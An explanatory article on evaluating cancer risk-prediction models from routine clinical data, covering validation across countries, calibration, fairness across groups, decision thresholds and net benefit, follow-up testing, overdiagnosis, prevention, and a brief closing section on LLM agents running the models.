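*Advancing cancer detection and treatment using longitudinal routine clinical data* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, for a model called Oncoformer. Oncoformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained on 17.7 million clinical visits by 3.67 million people in China. It combines patient records with chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.956 for cancers already present and 0.869 for cancers up to a year before diagnosis.

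| Predictor | Data | Horizon | AUROC or C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMO models | Blood tests, medical history and lifestyle in UK Biobank | 15 years | 0.83 for a composite |
| Danish models, tested in Denmark | Hospital diagnoses, family history and basic health factors, ages 16–75 | About 3 years | 0.81 on average for 20 cancers |
| Danish models, tested in UK Biobank | The same kinds of data, ages 50–75 | About 3 years | 0.66 on average |
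| Heart disease calculators | Mainly age, smoking, blood pressure and similar facts in UK Biobank | 10 years | 0.63 for any cancer, 0.70–0.81 for the best groups |
| Park and colleagues' gradient boosting models | Recorded diagnoses in All of Us | 1 year before diagnosis | 0.59 (stomach) to 0.90 (prostate) |
| Oncoformer | Patient records and chest X-rays | Up to 1 year | 0.869 |

The last column of this table isn't a fair basis for ranking the models, because Oncoformer's task is easier than that of the ESMO models in one important respect. A tumour that doctors will find within a year is usually there already and may be causing symptoms or showing on an X-ray. The two AUROCs therefore can't show whether Oncoformer is the better model, the worse one or simply a different tool.

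How researchers select people can matter as much as the horizon. Park and colleagues set the prediction date exactly 12 months before diagnosis for each cancer patient, and two years before the last recorded illness for people without cancer. A clinic can't set dates this way because it doesn't know who will be diagnosed or when. On any given day, some of its future cancer patients are one year from diagnosis and others are ten. The researchers also required at least five recorded diagnoses per person, which excluded many healthy people who rarely see a doctor.

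The studies also measure different mixes of cancers. The Danish average gives each of 20 cancers equal weight, however rare. In the heart disease study, "any cancer" mostly reflects common cancers, including breast and prostate cancer, which are hard to predict from heart disease risk factors. The ESMO composite leaves out cancers that routine data could not predict.

To rank the models, researchers would have to run them on the same people, for the same cancers and over the same period, as the University College London team did with its calculators and QCancer. QRISK3 would be a particularly useful comparison for the ESMO models because British practices already use it and it can be calculated from the same UK Biobank data that Koop's team used to train its models.

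## Testing the models in other countries and correcting their risk estimates

Europa Press reports that the ESMO team tested its models on UK Biobank participants from Scotland and Wales, on 42,036 people in the American All of Us programme and on more than three million people in the Japanese database JMDC. External validation means testing a model on people from a source not used to build it. The news accounts give no results for any of these groups, so readers can't tell from them whether the models work as well in the United States or Japan as in Britain.

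The AUROC of 0.83 is for a 15-year period, so it very probably comes from UK Biobank. All of Us opened nationwide only in 2018. JMDC has records from 2005, but so many people leave it that few have 15 years of data. The tests abroad therefore probably covered shorter periods, over which prediction is usually easier.

### How the test groups differ from the training data

The Scottish and Welsh volunteers provide the weakest test because they resemble the English volunteers in almost every way. They filled in the same questionnaires, gave blood under the same procedures and use the National Health Service. Most are of European descent, and all chose to take part. TRIPOD, the original version of the reporting checklist, ranks splitting one dataset by place (category 2b) below testing on separate data (category 3). Splitting by place is still a more demanding test than splitting at random, but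 a model could pass it and still fail in the United States or Japan.

All of Us differs much more. It accepts adults of any age and deliberately recruits groups that medical research has often left out. In the team's bile duct cancer study, about 61% of the All of Us records came from white people, 17% from Black people and 15% from Latinos, while 94% of the UK Biobank participants were white. The American women had an average body mass index of 31.5, compared with 27.1 in UK Biobank, and the American men reported drinking less than half as much alcohol. Their medical data came from more than 50 healthcare providers, and what a provider records can depend on a patient's insurance.

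JMDC covers employees of Japanese companies and their families, so it includes few people over 70, when many cancers are most common. Its diagnoses come from insurance claims, and a Japanese doctor may enter a suspected disease on a claim to justify a test. One advantage over American records is that JMDC members have standard annual check-ups, so healthy people have blood results too, as they do in UK Biobank. The causes of cancer also differ between countries. Stomach cancer, for example, is much more common in Japan than in Britain.

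Researchers can also test a model on data from later years. EMBL reports that the Danish models were trained on data from 1995 to 2014 and tested on data from 2015 to 2018. Such a test matters for the ESMO models because UK Biobank took its blood samples between 2006 and 2010. Since then, smoking has declined and drugs that cure hepatitis C have become available, so the same blood result may now indicate a different risk.

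### The bile duct cancer study

Van Haag and colleagues describe in detail the kind of testing that the news accounts only mention. Surgeons can attempt a cure in only about 35% of patients with bile duct cancer, mainly because doctors find it late. Guidelines recommend regular checks only for a few high-risk groups, and the researchers wanted a score that any clinic could calculate.

Their main model, built on UK Biobank data, had 154 routine inputs. They cut these to ten and then to five: age, the liver enzyme gamma-GT, and recorded diagnoses of inflamed bile ducts, a blocked bile duct and complications of cirrhosis. The AUROC barely fell, from a best of 0.72 to 0.71, although the five-input model was significantly worse than one with 75 inputs. A model with so few inputs is easier to test abroad, because another database needs only those five facts about each person.

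The team then applied the five-input model to four groups. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve that random guessing would produce, calculated from the numbers of people and cases.

| Test group | Records | Cases | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Area by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank: Scotland, Wales and Newcastle | 91,138 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.014 | 0.0009 |
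| Penn Medicine Biobank, Pennsylvania | 2,638 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.042 or 0.055 | 0.011 |
| All of Us | 330,433 | 362 | 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.0011 |
| JMDC | 8,425,522 | 723 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The paper gives 0.042 for Penn in its abstract and 0.055 in its results. The Japanese figure of 0.001 is far below the American ones, but it is roughly ten times the chance value, while the area at Penn was only four or five times the chance value.

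The AUROCs are less certain than the paper suggests. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.703 to 0.711 for the British test group, which is far too narrow for 82 cases. In a separate analysis, the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants and got a much more believable interval of 0.653 to 0.759 for the whole follow-up period. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is ±0.09 at Penn and ±0.02 in All of Us and JMDC. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the model's AUROC was higher in Japan than in Britain, but it could explain the Penn result.

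### Why the model seemed to do better abroad

The model did better on data from other countries, which is surprising because models usually do worse on data from elsewhere. The researchers attribute the better results in All of Us and JMDC to the shorter gap between blood test and diagnosis, and this is probably the main reason. In All of Us, they looked only five years ahead. In the British test group, the AUROC was 0.96 for cancers diagnosed within three years of the blood sample and fell to 0.71 over 14 years. The 0.96 must be based on very few cases, since only 82 people in the group developed the cancer in the whole period.

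If that is right, the American AUROC of 0.80 should be compared with the British result over five years rather than 14. The paper reports that accuracy in UK Biobank was best in the first three to five years. If the British five-year AUROC was above 0.80, the model did worse in America than in Britain over the same period, which is the usual pattern.

Age is another likely reason. The women in All of Us were on average as old as those in UK Biobank, about 57, but their ages varied almost twice as much. A wider age range makes ranking easier, as it did for the Danish models.

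The researchers also compared groups of patients in TriNetX, a network that holds the records of about 155 million patients. TriNetX doesn't release data on individuals, so they could not calculate an AUROC. The rate of bile duct cancer rose with the number of the model's risk factors people had, reaching about 80 times the rate in a healthy comparison group. That ratio is so large partly because the comparison group had none of the known risk factors. It would be smaller in a comparison with ordinary patients, whose risk would be higher.

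### The number needed to screen

Van Haag and colleagues report a number needed to screen of 79 in All of Us, meaning that one in 79 people the model flagged was diagnosed with bile duct cancer within five years. Scanning people soon after they were flagged would find fewer cancers, because some of the tumours would not yet have formed.

The figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose in each test group to maximise Youden's J, the percentage of future cases flagged minus the percentage of healthy people flagged. The table's share of people flagged is calculated from the paper's other figures.

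| Test group | Future cases flagged | People flagged | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 73% | 46% | 693 |
| Penn | 57% | 11% | 18 |
| All of Us | 63% | 5% | 79 |
| JMDC | 79% | 32% | 4,693 |

Bile duct cancer was about equally common in the UK Biobank and All of Us groups, at roughly one case per 1,000 records. The UK Biobank number is nearly nine times the All of Us number mainly because the threshold flagged almost half the UK participants. The Japanese number is high mainly because fewer than one person in 10,000 had the cancer. The abstract gives only the 79.

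All four numbers are also somewhat too favorable, because the researchers set each threshold knowing who had developed cancer, while a clinic has to set one before it knows.

In the All of Us test, 63% of the cases were found among 5% of the records, which suggests that the model relied mainly on a few telling diagnoses, probably including a blocked bile duct. The researchers kept this blockage as an input because it can be harmless and precede cancer by years, but a tumour can also cause it. The paper doesn't make clear whether they excluded cancers diagnosed in the first year from the All of Us test, as they did in UK Biobank. If they did not, the model may partly have been detecting tumours that were about to be diagnosed.

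### When the key blood test is missing

Gamma-GT was the most important blood result in the model, but American doctors seldom order it. They mostly use it to find out whether another abnormal result comes from the liver. At Penn, 94% of the patients had no gamma-GT value, so the researchers tested the five-input model only on the 2,638 people, out of 43,598, who had complete data.

About 1.1% of those 2,638 patients had bile duct cancer, compared with 0.25% of the full Penn group. Many had probably been given the gamma-GT test because a doctor already suspected liver trouble, and it is harder to pick out future cancer patients among people who are all somewhat unwell. The researchers also tried a version without gamma-GT on the full group, and its AUROC was 0.83. The two versions were tested on different people, so this result doesn't mean that leaving out the blood test improves the model.

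In All of Us, gamma-GT was missing from 97.5% of the records, so the researchers estimated the missing values from each person's other data. The version of the model without gamma-GT did about as well. The American results are therefore reasonable evidence for the other four inputs but almost none for gamma-GT. JMDC is a better test of the complete model, because Japanese check-ups normally include gamma-GT.

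The same difficulty could be greater for the ESMO models, since much of their predictive power comes from blood tests. The news accounts don't report how many of the 42,036 Americans had all the necessary test results or how the team filled in missing ones.

### Checking whether the percentages are right

A model can rank people equally well in two countries and still give the wrong percentages in one of them. To check the percentages, researchers usually draw a calibration plot. They sort people by predicted risk, divide them into ten equal groups and plot the share of each group who developed the cancer against the group's average predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal line where the two values are equal. Points below the line mean that the predicted risks are too high.

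Two numbers summarise the plot. Researchers fit this formula to the people in the test group:

log-odds of cancer = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The calibration slope is b and the intercept is a. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. To find out whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, researchers fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. A negative intercept then means that the risks are too high.

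Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 2% in a new country, but only 1% of people there develop the cancer. The simplest correction is to halve everyone's odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 6% has odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. Half of that is 0.032, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Similarly, a predicted risk of 1% becomes about 0.5%. The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

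Halving the odds doesn't correct a wrong slope. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 0.5% for one group and 8% for another, but the true rates are 1% and 4%. The model exaggerates the difference between the groups, so its slope is below 1, at about 0.5. This often happens when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. Halving the odds would correct the high-risk group's estimate but lower the low-risk group's to 0.25%, even further from the true 1%. Researchers also have to adjust the slope, which brings the estimates closer together. This doesn't change the ranking either, as long as the slope is positive.

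These corrections, called recalibration, require data on local people whose outcomes are already known, and researchers should check the corrected model on other people. Recalibration also can't fix a model that ranks people poorly by risk. For example, if a blood test doesn't predict cancer in Japan, changing the percentages won't make the test predictive there.

### How well calibrated was the bile duct model?

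Van Haag and colleagues used Platt scaling, which turns a model's scores into probabilities with a formula that has a slope and an intercept. They estimated both from the English training data and applied the formula unchanged to the other groups, which makes this a proper test of whether the probabilities are accurate in new places.

They report that calibration "remained stable" in All of Us, but the two figures they give in support are weak evidence. The first is a Brier score of 0.001, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, counting cancer as 1 and no cancer as 0. Lower is better, but for a cancer this rare, almost any model that predicts low risks gets a low score. A useless model that gave everyone in All of Us the same risk, the group average of 0.11%, would also get a Brier score of 0.001. It would also match the second figure, a log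 loss of 0.009. The calibration slope and intercept would be much more informative, but the main text doesn't give them.

Even good average calibration in All of Us could be partly a coincidence. About 1.3 in 1,000 UK Biobank participants developed the cancer over roughly 14 years of follow-up, and about 1.1 in 1,000 All of Us records were followed by a diagnosis within five years. The yearly rate was therefore more than twice as high in the American data, but the shorter period roughly offset the difference. A doctor who presented the score to an American patient as a 14-year risk would probably understate that risk considerably.

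The researchers call the calibration "moderate" and blame the small number of cases, which they say fell short of the recommended minimum of 200 for external validation. The British test group, with 82 cases, and Penn, with 28, did fall short, but All of Us and JMDC did not. The minimum matters because calibration is hard to judge from few cases. With 28 observed cases at Penn, the number to expect in a similar group could be anywhere from about 19 to 40, so a model that overstated the risk by a third might look perfectly calibrated.

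The ESMO team has about 500 models and at least three test groups, so it may have to check calibration for well over a thousand combinations of model and group. The news accounts mention none of these checks. Until the team publishes them, a clinic could use the models to rank patients but should not quote their risk percentages.

### Checking for unequal performance

A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups, so researchers test it separately for each ancestry group, for men and women, and for richer and poorer areas. They compare how well the model ranks people by risk within each group and whether its predicted risks match the observed cancer rates. They also apply the same risk threshold to everyone and compare the share of future cases it flags in each group.

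If a model predicts 100 cancers among 10,000 people and exactly 100 occur, its overall calibration is perfect. But it could have predicted 92 cases in the majority group, where 88 occurred, and eight in a minority group, where 12 occurred. The model may be understating the minority's risk by a third, or the difference may be due to chance. If the true expected number were eight, 12 or more cases would occur about one time in nine.

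Van Haag and colleagues conclude that their model generalises across ethnicities. Their main evidence is that it ranked people well by risk in American and Japanese data, where the mix of ancestries differs from UK Biobank's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model works equally well for white and Black Americans, and the main text gives no separate AUROCs for the two groups. *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* does report that the team's liver cancer models were robust across ethnic subgroups.

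Separate results for each racial or ethnic group would be imprecise for bile duct cancer. The 362 cases in All of Us include 225 in white people, 63 in Black people and 48 in Latinos. (One person can supply several records, so there may be fewer patients than cases.) With an AUROC of around 0.80, the margins of error would be roughly 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06. If the model were clearly worse for Black patients, with an AUROC of, say, 0.75 instead of 0.80, the difference would probably not be statistically significant. UK Biobank is even less useful for this comparison, because at least 95% of its cases were in white people. The British test group had 82 cases, of which probably only a handful were in people who weren't white.

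Men and women are easier to compare because both groups are large. In UK Biobank, bile duct cancer was about 15% more common in men than in women. In All of Us it was about 80% more common, partly because the men there were on average over five years older than the women. The five-input model includes age but not sex, so it gives the same risk to a man and a woman with the same age, gamma-GT and diagnoses. Its estimates may therefore be nearly right for both sexes in Britain but wrong in America, which could be checked with a separate calibration plot for each sex.

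Deprivation could cause a similar error. In UK Biobank, men who developed bile duct cancer came from more deprived areas than men who did not, but there was hardly any difference among women. The model has no input for deprivation, so it may understate the risk of men in poor areas unless their gamma-GT levels and diagnoses already reflect it.

Some unfairness is harder to detect because it affects the records. If poorer patients see a doctor less often, their cirrhosis is less likely to be recorded, and the model will give them lower scores than equally ill patients with better care. Their cancers may also be missed or recorded as something else, in which case the low scores would look correct on a calibration plot.

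The ESMO team's American group is too small to answer such questions for rare cancers. Estimating an AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.03 takes about 200 cases in each ancestry group, or about 180,000 people per group for bile duct cancer. If the team's 42,036 Americans had the same mix of ancestries as the people in the bile duct study, about 7,300 were Black, and about eight of them would develop bile duct cancer within five years. JMDC's three million people are enough to compare men with women for most cancers, but nearly all of them are Japanese, so they are not enough to compare ancestries.

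## Deciding who counts as high risk and what happens next

A risk model gives each person a score, and a clinic has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. The news accounts of the ESMO study don't include any thresholds, so the main example in this section is invented.

### One threshold for 100,000 people

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people will develop a certain cancer. A model flags 10,000 people, including 600 of the 1,000. Its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 6%, so a clinic that examines everyone flagged will examine about 17 people for each one who will develop the cancer. The other 9,400 people flagged will never develop the cancer, and the model misses 400 people who will.

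Suppose the cancer is ten times rarer, and the model again flags 10,000 people with a sensitivity of 60%. Those flagged include 60 of the 100 future cases, so the positive predictive value falls to 0.6% and the clinic examines about 167 people for each future case.

Returning to the more common cancer, the clinic can move the threshold up or down.

| Threshold | People flagged | Future cancers among them | Future cancers missed | Positive predictive value | People examined per cancer |
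|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 290 | 710 | 14.5% | 7 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 6% | 17 |
| Low | 30,000 | 850 | 150 | 2.8% | 35 |

Lowering the threshold means examining more people for each additional cancer than the last column shows. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,000 people but only 250 cancers, so the clinic examines 80 more people for each additional cancer.

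The prediction horizon also matters, because a single scan today would find few of the 1,000 cancers if they will appear over 15 years. Scanning the 10,000 flagged people every six months for 15 years would take about 300,000 scans, or 500 for each of the 600 cancers. A figure such as "17 people per cancer" can therefore greatly understate how much scanning long-term prescreening would require.

### Weighing missed cancers against needless tests

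To choose a threshold, doctors have to decide how many needless tests they would accept to find one cancer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is a risk of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are needless, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

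The right risk threshold depends on the follow-up test. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause a serious infection, but Vickers and colleagues still think it unreasonable to require a cancer risk above 20% before having one. For a skin biopsy, which is much safer, they consider a threshold of 2% or 3% plausible. More effective treatment also lowers the threshold, because finding the cancer then does more good.

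Net benefit combines the cancers found and the needless tests in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged people who develop the cancer, FP (false positives) is the number who don't, n is the number of people in the population, and t is the threshold as a risk. Suppose the middle threshold is a risk of 2%, so that t/(1 − t) is 1/49 and 49 needless tests weigh as much as one cancer found. The calculation is:

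600/100,000 − 9,400/100,000 × 1/49 = 0.0041

This is as good as finding about 410 cancers per 100,000 people without a single needless test.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with testing everyone and testing no one. The next table gives three points on such a curve, assuming high and low risk thresholds of 8% and 0.7%. Net benefit is in cancers found per 100,000 people.

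| Risk threshold | Needless tests that weigh as much as one cancer | Using the model | Testing everyone | Testing no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.5 | 141 | −7,609 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 408 | −1,020 | 0 |
| 0.7% | 142 | 645 | 302 | 0 |

The model is the best choice in all three rows. Testing everyone is better than testing no one only in the last row, where the test is so harmless that 142 needless tests are acceptable to find one cancer.

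*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model is better than testing no one if its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than testing everyone if the cancer rate among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. In the example, the positive predictive value is 6% and the cancer rate among unflagged people is 0.44%, so at a threshold of 2% the model is better than testing no one or testing everyone.

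For the rarer cancer, the positive predictive value of 0.6% is below the 2% threshold. The net benefit is about −143 per 100,000 people, so testing no one would be better than testing the 10,000 people the model flags. The clinic would have to flag fewer people or use a less harmful test.

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold t doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of the test. Net benefit also counts every flagged person who develops the cancer as a full benefit, including those whom earlier diagnosis wouldn't help. If a model's predicted risks are wrong, a 2% threshold selects the wrong people.

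*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve, alongside the AUROC, a calibration plot and the distribution of predicted risks.

### Starting with a gentle test

Ceballos reports that Koop's team advises doctors to follow up a high score with minimally invasive tests first, because many people with high scores would never develop the disease. The article doesn't name the tests.

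Suppose a blood test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of people without cancer. For simplicity, this example assumes that the 600 cancers in the flagged group are already detectable. The test is positive for 480 people with cancer and 940 without, so 1,420 people go on to a biopsy or similar procedure instead of 10,000. About one in three of them has cancer. The test misses a further 120 cancers, so only 480 of the original 1,000 are found.

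### The next test for lung, liver and oesophageal cancer

For lung cancer, the next test is a low-dose CT scan, a detailed X-ray of the chest that takes a few seconds. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a yearly scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. England's screening programme invites people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and already routinely uses risk calculators to decide which of them get a scan. The threshold on one of these calculators is a 1.51% risk of lung cancer over six years.

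The main harm of lung screening comes from small spots on the scan that turn out to be scars or old infections. In the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, more than 95% of suspicious scans were false alarms. Most false alarms lead only to another scan, but some lead to surgery or a needle biopsy, which can collapse a lung. Repeated scans also add a small dose of radiation.

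Doctors typically offer liver cancer screening to people with confirmed cirrhosis or severe liver disease. The screening uses ultrasound, which is painless and involves no radiation. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Blood test may improve early liver cancer detection in cirrhosis* says current guidelines recommend an ultrasound every six months, with or without a blood test for alpha-fetoprotein, a protein that some liver tumours release.

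In people with cirrhosis, ultrasound finds only about half of early liver cancers and raises a false alarm in about 9% of people without the disease. At that rate, scanning the 10,000 flagged people in the example once would produce roughly 900 false alarms. Livers without cirrhosis are easier to examine, so the real number might be lower. People with a suspicious ultrasound need a CT or MRI scan, and a few need a biopsy, which can cause bleeding. A newer blood test, HelioLiver Dx, detected more cancers than the standard methods, but AGA's report concerns people with cirrhosis, and many people flagged by a risk model would not have been diagnosed with it.

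For those people, it may make more sense to check for liver disease before looking for a tumour. A doctor can test for hepatitis viruses and measure the liver's stiffness with a painless scan. If the scan leads to a diagnosis of cirrhosis, the patient qualifies for regular ultrasound under existing guidelines. Carolin Schneider, who co-led the team's liver cancer study, told AACR that many people with undiagnosed cirrhosis or other risk factors might benefit from screening.

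The standard test for oesophageal cancer is an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. It is uncomfortable, often requires sedation and in rare cases tears the oesophagus. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2022 guideline suggests a single endoscopy for people with long-term acid reflux and at least three other risk factors, such as male sex, smoking, obesity or an age over 50. The purpose is to find Barrett's oesophagus before it leads to cancer.

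The capsule sponge is a gentler alternative. The patient swallows a small capsule on a thread, the capsule dissolves and releases a sponge, and a nurse pulls the sponge out with cells from the lining of the oesophagus. The test fits the ESMO team's advice well, but doctors use it mainly to find Barrett's oesophagus, so it is much less useful for the type of cancer linked to smoking and heavy drinking. The news accounts don't distinguish between the two main types of oesophageal cancer. A diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus usually means years of repeat endoscopies, even though most people who have it never develop cancer.

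### Cancers with no good next test

Park and colleagues list pancreatic, ovarian, stomach and liver cancer among those that lack evidence-based screening strategies, although screening for liver cancer does exist for narrow groups. Five-year survival for pancreatic cancer is 44% when doctors find it early and 3% when they find it late. That gap is a good reason to look for a test, but it doesn't show that testing people with high scores would save lives.

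Park's team compared its model with newly diagnosed diabetes, which can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer, as a way to choose people at high risk. People with new diabetes made up 13% of the group and had about 12% of the pancreatic cancers, so choosing them was no better than choosing at random. The 13% with the highest model scores had about 44% of the cancers (calculated from the paper's rounded figures).

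That is a large improvement, but it would be hard to use. Suppose 20 of 100,000 adults develop pancreatic cancer in a year. The 13,000 with the highest scores would include about nine of them. Doctors can look for small pancreatic tumours with MRI or an ultrasound probe on an endoscope, but few health services could examine 13,000 people to find nine cancers. Examining a much smaller group, such as people with a high-risk gene variant or several affected relatives, is more realistic.

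Ultrasound and a blood test can find some ovarian tumours early, but screening with them did not reduce deaths in a large British trial. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the obvious next test is a blood count, which the risk model has probably already used. If the count is normal, a doctor can do little except repeat the test.

Blood tests that look for traces of many cancers at once might eventually fill some of these gaps. Existing tests have limited sensitivity, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Liquid biopsy for early cancer detection* (2026), so a patient with a high risk score and a negative result could still have a tumour. Until better tests exist, telling people they have a high risk of pancreatic cancer may worry them without giving them much to do about it.

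### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Further tests can correct a false alarm but not an overdiagnosis, because the biopsy result is right. The patient may then have surgery or radiotherapy with no chance of benefit. Nobody can tell which patients this has happened to, because a successfully treated harmless tumour looks the same as a cured dangerous one.

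Prostate cancer is the best-known example of overdiagnosis. Vickers and colleagues treat the discovery of a low-grade prostate tumour as overdiagnosis and count only high-grade cancers as worth finding. Slow-growing lung tumours can also be overdiagnosed, particularly in heavy smokers, who may die of heart disease first.

Overdiagnosis can also make a risk model look better than it is. Suppose the clinic scans all 10,000 flagged people and finds harmless tumours in 200 of them, as well as the 600 cancers that would have appeared anyway. The positive predictive value rises from 6% to 8%, although the extra diagnoses have helped no one. If researchers then retrain the model on these records, it will rate people like those 200 as high risk, and the clinic will test more of them. Researchers can limit this effect by training models to predict advanced or aggressive cancers instead of all diagnoses.

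### False reassurance, anxiety and workload

At the middle threshold, 40% of the future cancers in the example occur in the 90,000 people whom the model didn't flag. Their risk is low, about one in 225 on average, but someone told they are at low risk may take that to mean "no cancer" and skip a mammogram or ignore blood in their stool. A doctor could make the same mistake and delay investigating a new symptom, which a low 15-year score doesn't justify.

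Doctors need a different kind of model for patients with symptoms. Health Tech World's *Algorithms can help GPs predict which of their patients have undiagnosed cancer* reports that the National Health Service already uses QCancer scores to identify people who may have an undiagnosed cancer and call them in for tests. A doctor should not let a low long-term risk score override a high QCancer score.

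Of the 10,000 flagged people, 94% won't develop the cancer within 15 years, but all of them may worry about it. Even after a normal scan, a tumour could start five years later. Doctors can help by saying "six in 100 people with your score develop this cancer over 15 years", which is more informative and less frightening than "you are at high risk".

The burden on patients and clinics grows quickly as clinics add models for more cancers. If 20 models each flagged 10% of people, and the scores were unrelated, 88% of people would have at least one high score. If each model flagged only 1%, 18% would. The real shares would be lower because some people, such as heavy smokers, tend to score high for several cancers, and some cancers affect only one sex. But a clinic that sets each threshold separately could still send a large part of its patients for tests. People with symptoms need the same scanners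 and endoscopists, so the extra tests could lengthen waiting lists and delay their diagnoses.

### Who could gain from prescreening

Prescreening can reduce this workload if it replaces existing tests. Suppose a health service already tests all 100,000 people in the example. Testing only the 10,000 people the model flags would avoid 89,600 needless tests but miss 400 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as doing 49 needless tests, the overall benefit is equivalent to avoiding 70,000 needless tests without missing any cancers.

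Vickers and colleagues use invented data to work through a more realistic case, in which urologists biopsy every man with a raised PSA, although only 10% of these men have high-grade cancer. At a risk threshold of 10%, a model with an AUROC of 0.79 is as good as a strategy that avoids about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. This fairly ordinary model is useful because the existing rule leads to so many unpleasant biopsies.

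PLAN-B, the Korean model for people with chronic hepatitis B, identifies a group whose risk of liver cancer over eight years is below 0.5%, according to *Risk Scores for Stratifying Hepatocellular Carcinoma and Optimizing Surveillance Strategies*. Patients in this group who now have regular scans might also safely have fewer.

A model could also select people whom current rules exclude, especially when those rules are based on age. *Projecting Individualized Probabilities of Lifetime Total Cancer Risk Across a Population* (2026) combines 38 models of specific cancers, using 118 variables, to estimate the risk of UK Biobank participants. Women in their forties at the 90th percentile of risk for their age had a 7.4% chance of cancer within ten years, compared with 7.3% for women aged 60 to 70 at the 20th percentile. A rule that tests every woman over 60 and none under 50 would exclude the younger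 group despite its nearly equal risk.

The two women may still need different tests. The figures are for all cancers together, so the younger woman's risk may come mostly from breast cancer and the older woman's from bowel cancer. Park and colleagues make a stronger case for using predicted risk in bowel cancer, which has become more common in younger adults. Their model did no better than the rule of testing everyone from age 45, but a clinic could use it alongside the rule to look for people under 45 at unusually high risk.

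The best candidates for follow-up among the ESMO results are probably people with signs of liver damage but no liver diagnosis. Current rules miss them, the tests are gentle, and a doctor can often treat what those tests find. For lung cancer, the gain over the existing age and smoking rules is likely to be smaller.

### Using the scores for prevention

Koop also proposed using the models to guide prevention, which avoids many of the problems of testing. Advice to stop smoking, for example, does not lead to a biopsy, and it is useful even to someone who would never have developed cancer.

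*Projecting Individualized Probabilities of Lifetime Total Cancer Risk Across a Population* estimates how much cancer risk people could avoid. It compares each UK Biobank participant's calculated lifetime risk with the risk they would have if all their modifiable risk factors were at ideal levels.

| | Median lifetime risk now | With ideal risk factors | Spread of the middle half now | Spread with ideal risk factors |
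|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 29.5% | 20.5% | 8.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Women | 21.0% | 16.5% | 8.8 points | 4.9 points |

The median risk falls by nearly a third in men and about a fifth in women. The spread shrinks by roughly half, which suggests that modifiable factors account for much of the difference in risk between participants. Most of the remaining risk comes from things people can't change, such as inherited variants and chance.

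These estimates are projections, not results from people who changed their habits. They assume that the modifiable factors cause cancer to the extent that the models imply and that changing them removes the added risk. But a 60-year-old who quits smoking lowers their risk of lung cancer only partway, and it stays higher than that of someone who never smoked. Very few people would reach the ideal level on every factor. The estimates are therefore better read as an upper limit on what middle-aged people could achieve by changing their habits.

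A clinic also has to decide whether to focus on people with high scores. Suppose a programme lowers everyone's risk by a fifth. Among the 10,000 flagged people in the example, it prevents 120 cancers, or one for every 83 people. Among the other 90,000, it prevents 80, or one for every 1,125. Expensive help, such as months of individual coaching, is much better value in the flagged group. But a measure that costs little per person, such as a higher tobacco tax, should cover everyone, because limiting it to the flagged group would miss 80 of the 200 preventable cancers.

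Doctors can already find many of the people who would benefit without a new model. They can offer help to every smoker, and HDR UK suggests that existing heart disease calculators could also aid cancer prevention. The ESMO models would be most useful where blood tests reveal a treatable problem that neither the patient nor the doctor had noticed. For example, a high liver cancer score could prompt a test for hepatitis C, which a course of tablets can usually cure.

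Preventive drugs need a higher threshold than advice because they can cause harm. Vickers and colleagues describe a heart drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, only patients with a risk above 5% gain more than they lose. With the same figures for a cancer drug, the 10,000 flagged people in the example would gain slightly on average, because a fifth of their average 6% risk is 1.2%, just above the 1% risk of the side effect. But flagged people with risks between 2% and 5% would be better off without the drug.

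## Having language-model agents run the risk models

Before a clinic can act on a score, someone has to find the relevant facts in a patient's record, enter them correctly and choose the right model from about 500. Koop's team built a tool called PRE-Screen so that a large language model (LLM) agent could run the models. An LLM is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent can also call other programs, known as tools, while it carries out a task.

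An LLM can answer a question about cancer risk without using any tool. Asked about a 58-year-old man with raised liver enzymes, it may give a ten-year liver cancer risk of 3% because that number fits its training text, possibly without calculating anything. Asked again, it could give 1% or 6%. A trained risk model normally returns the same output for the same input.

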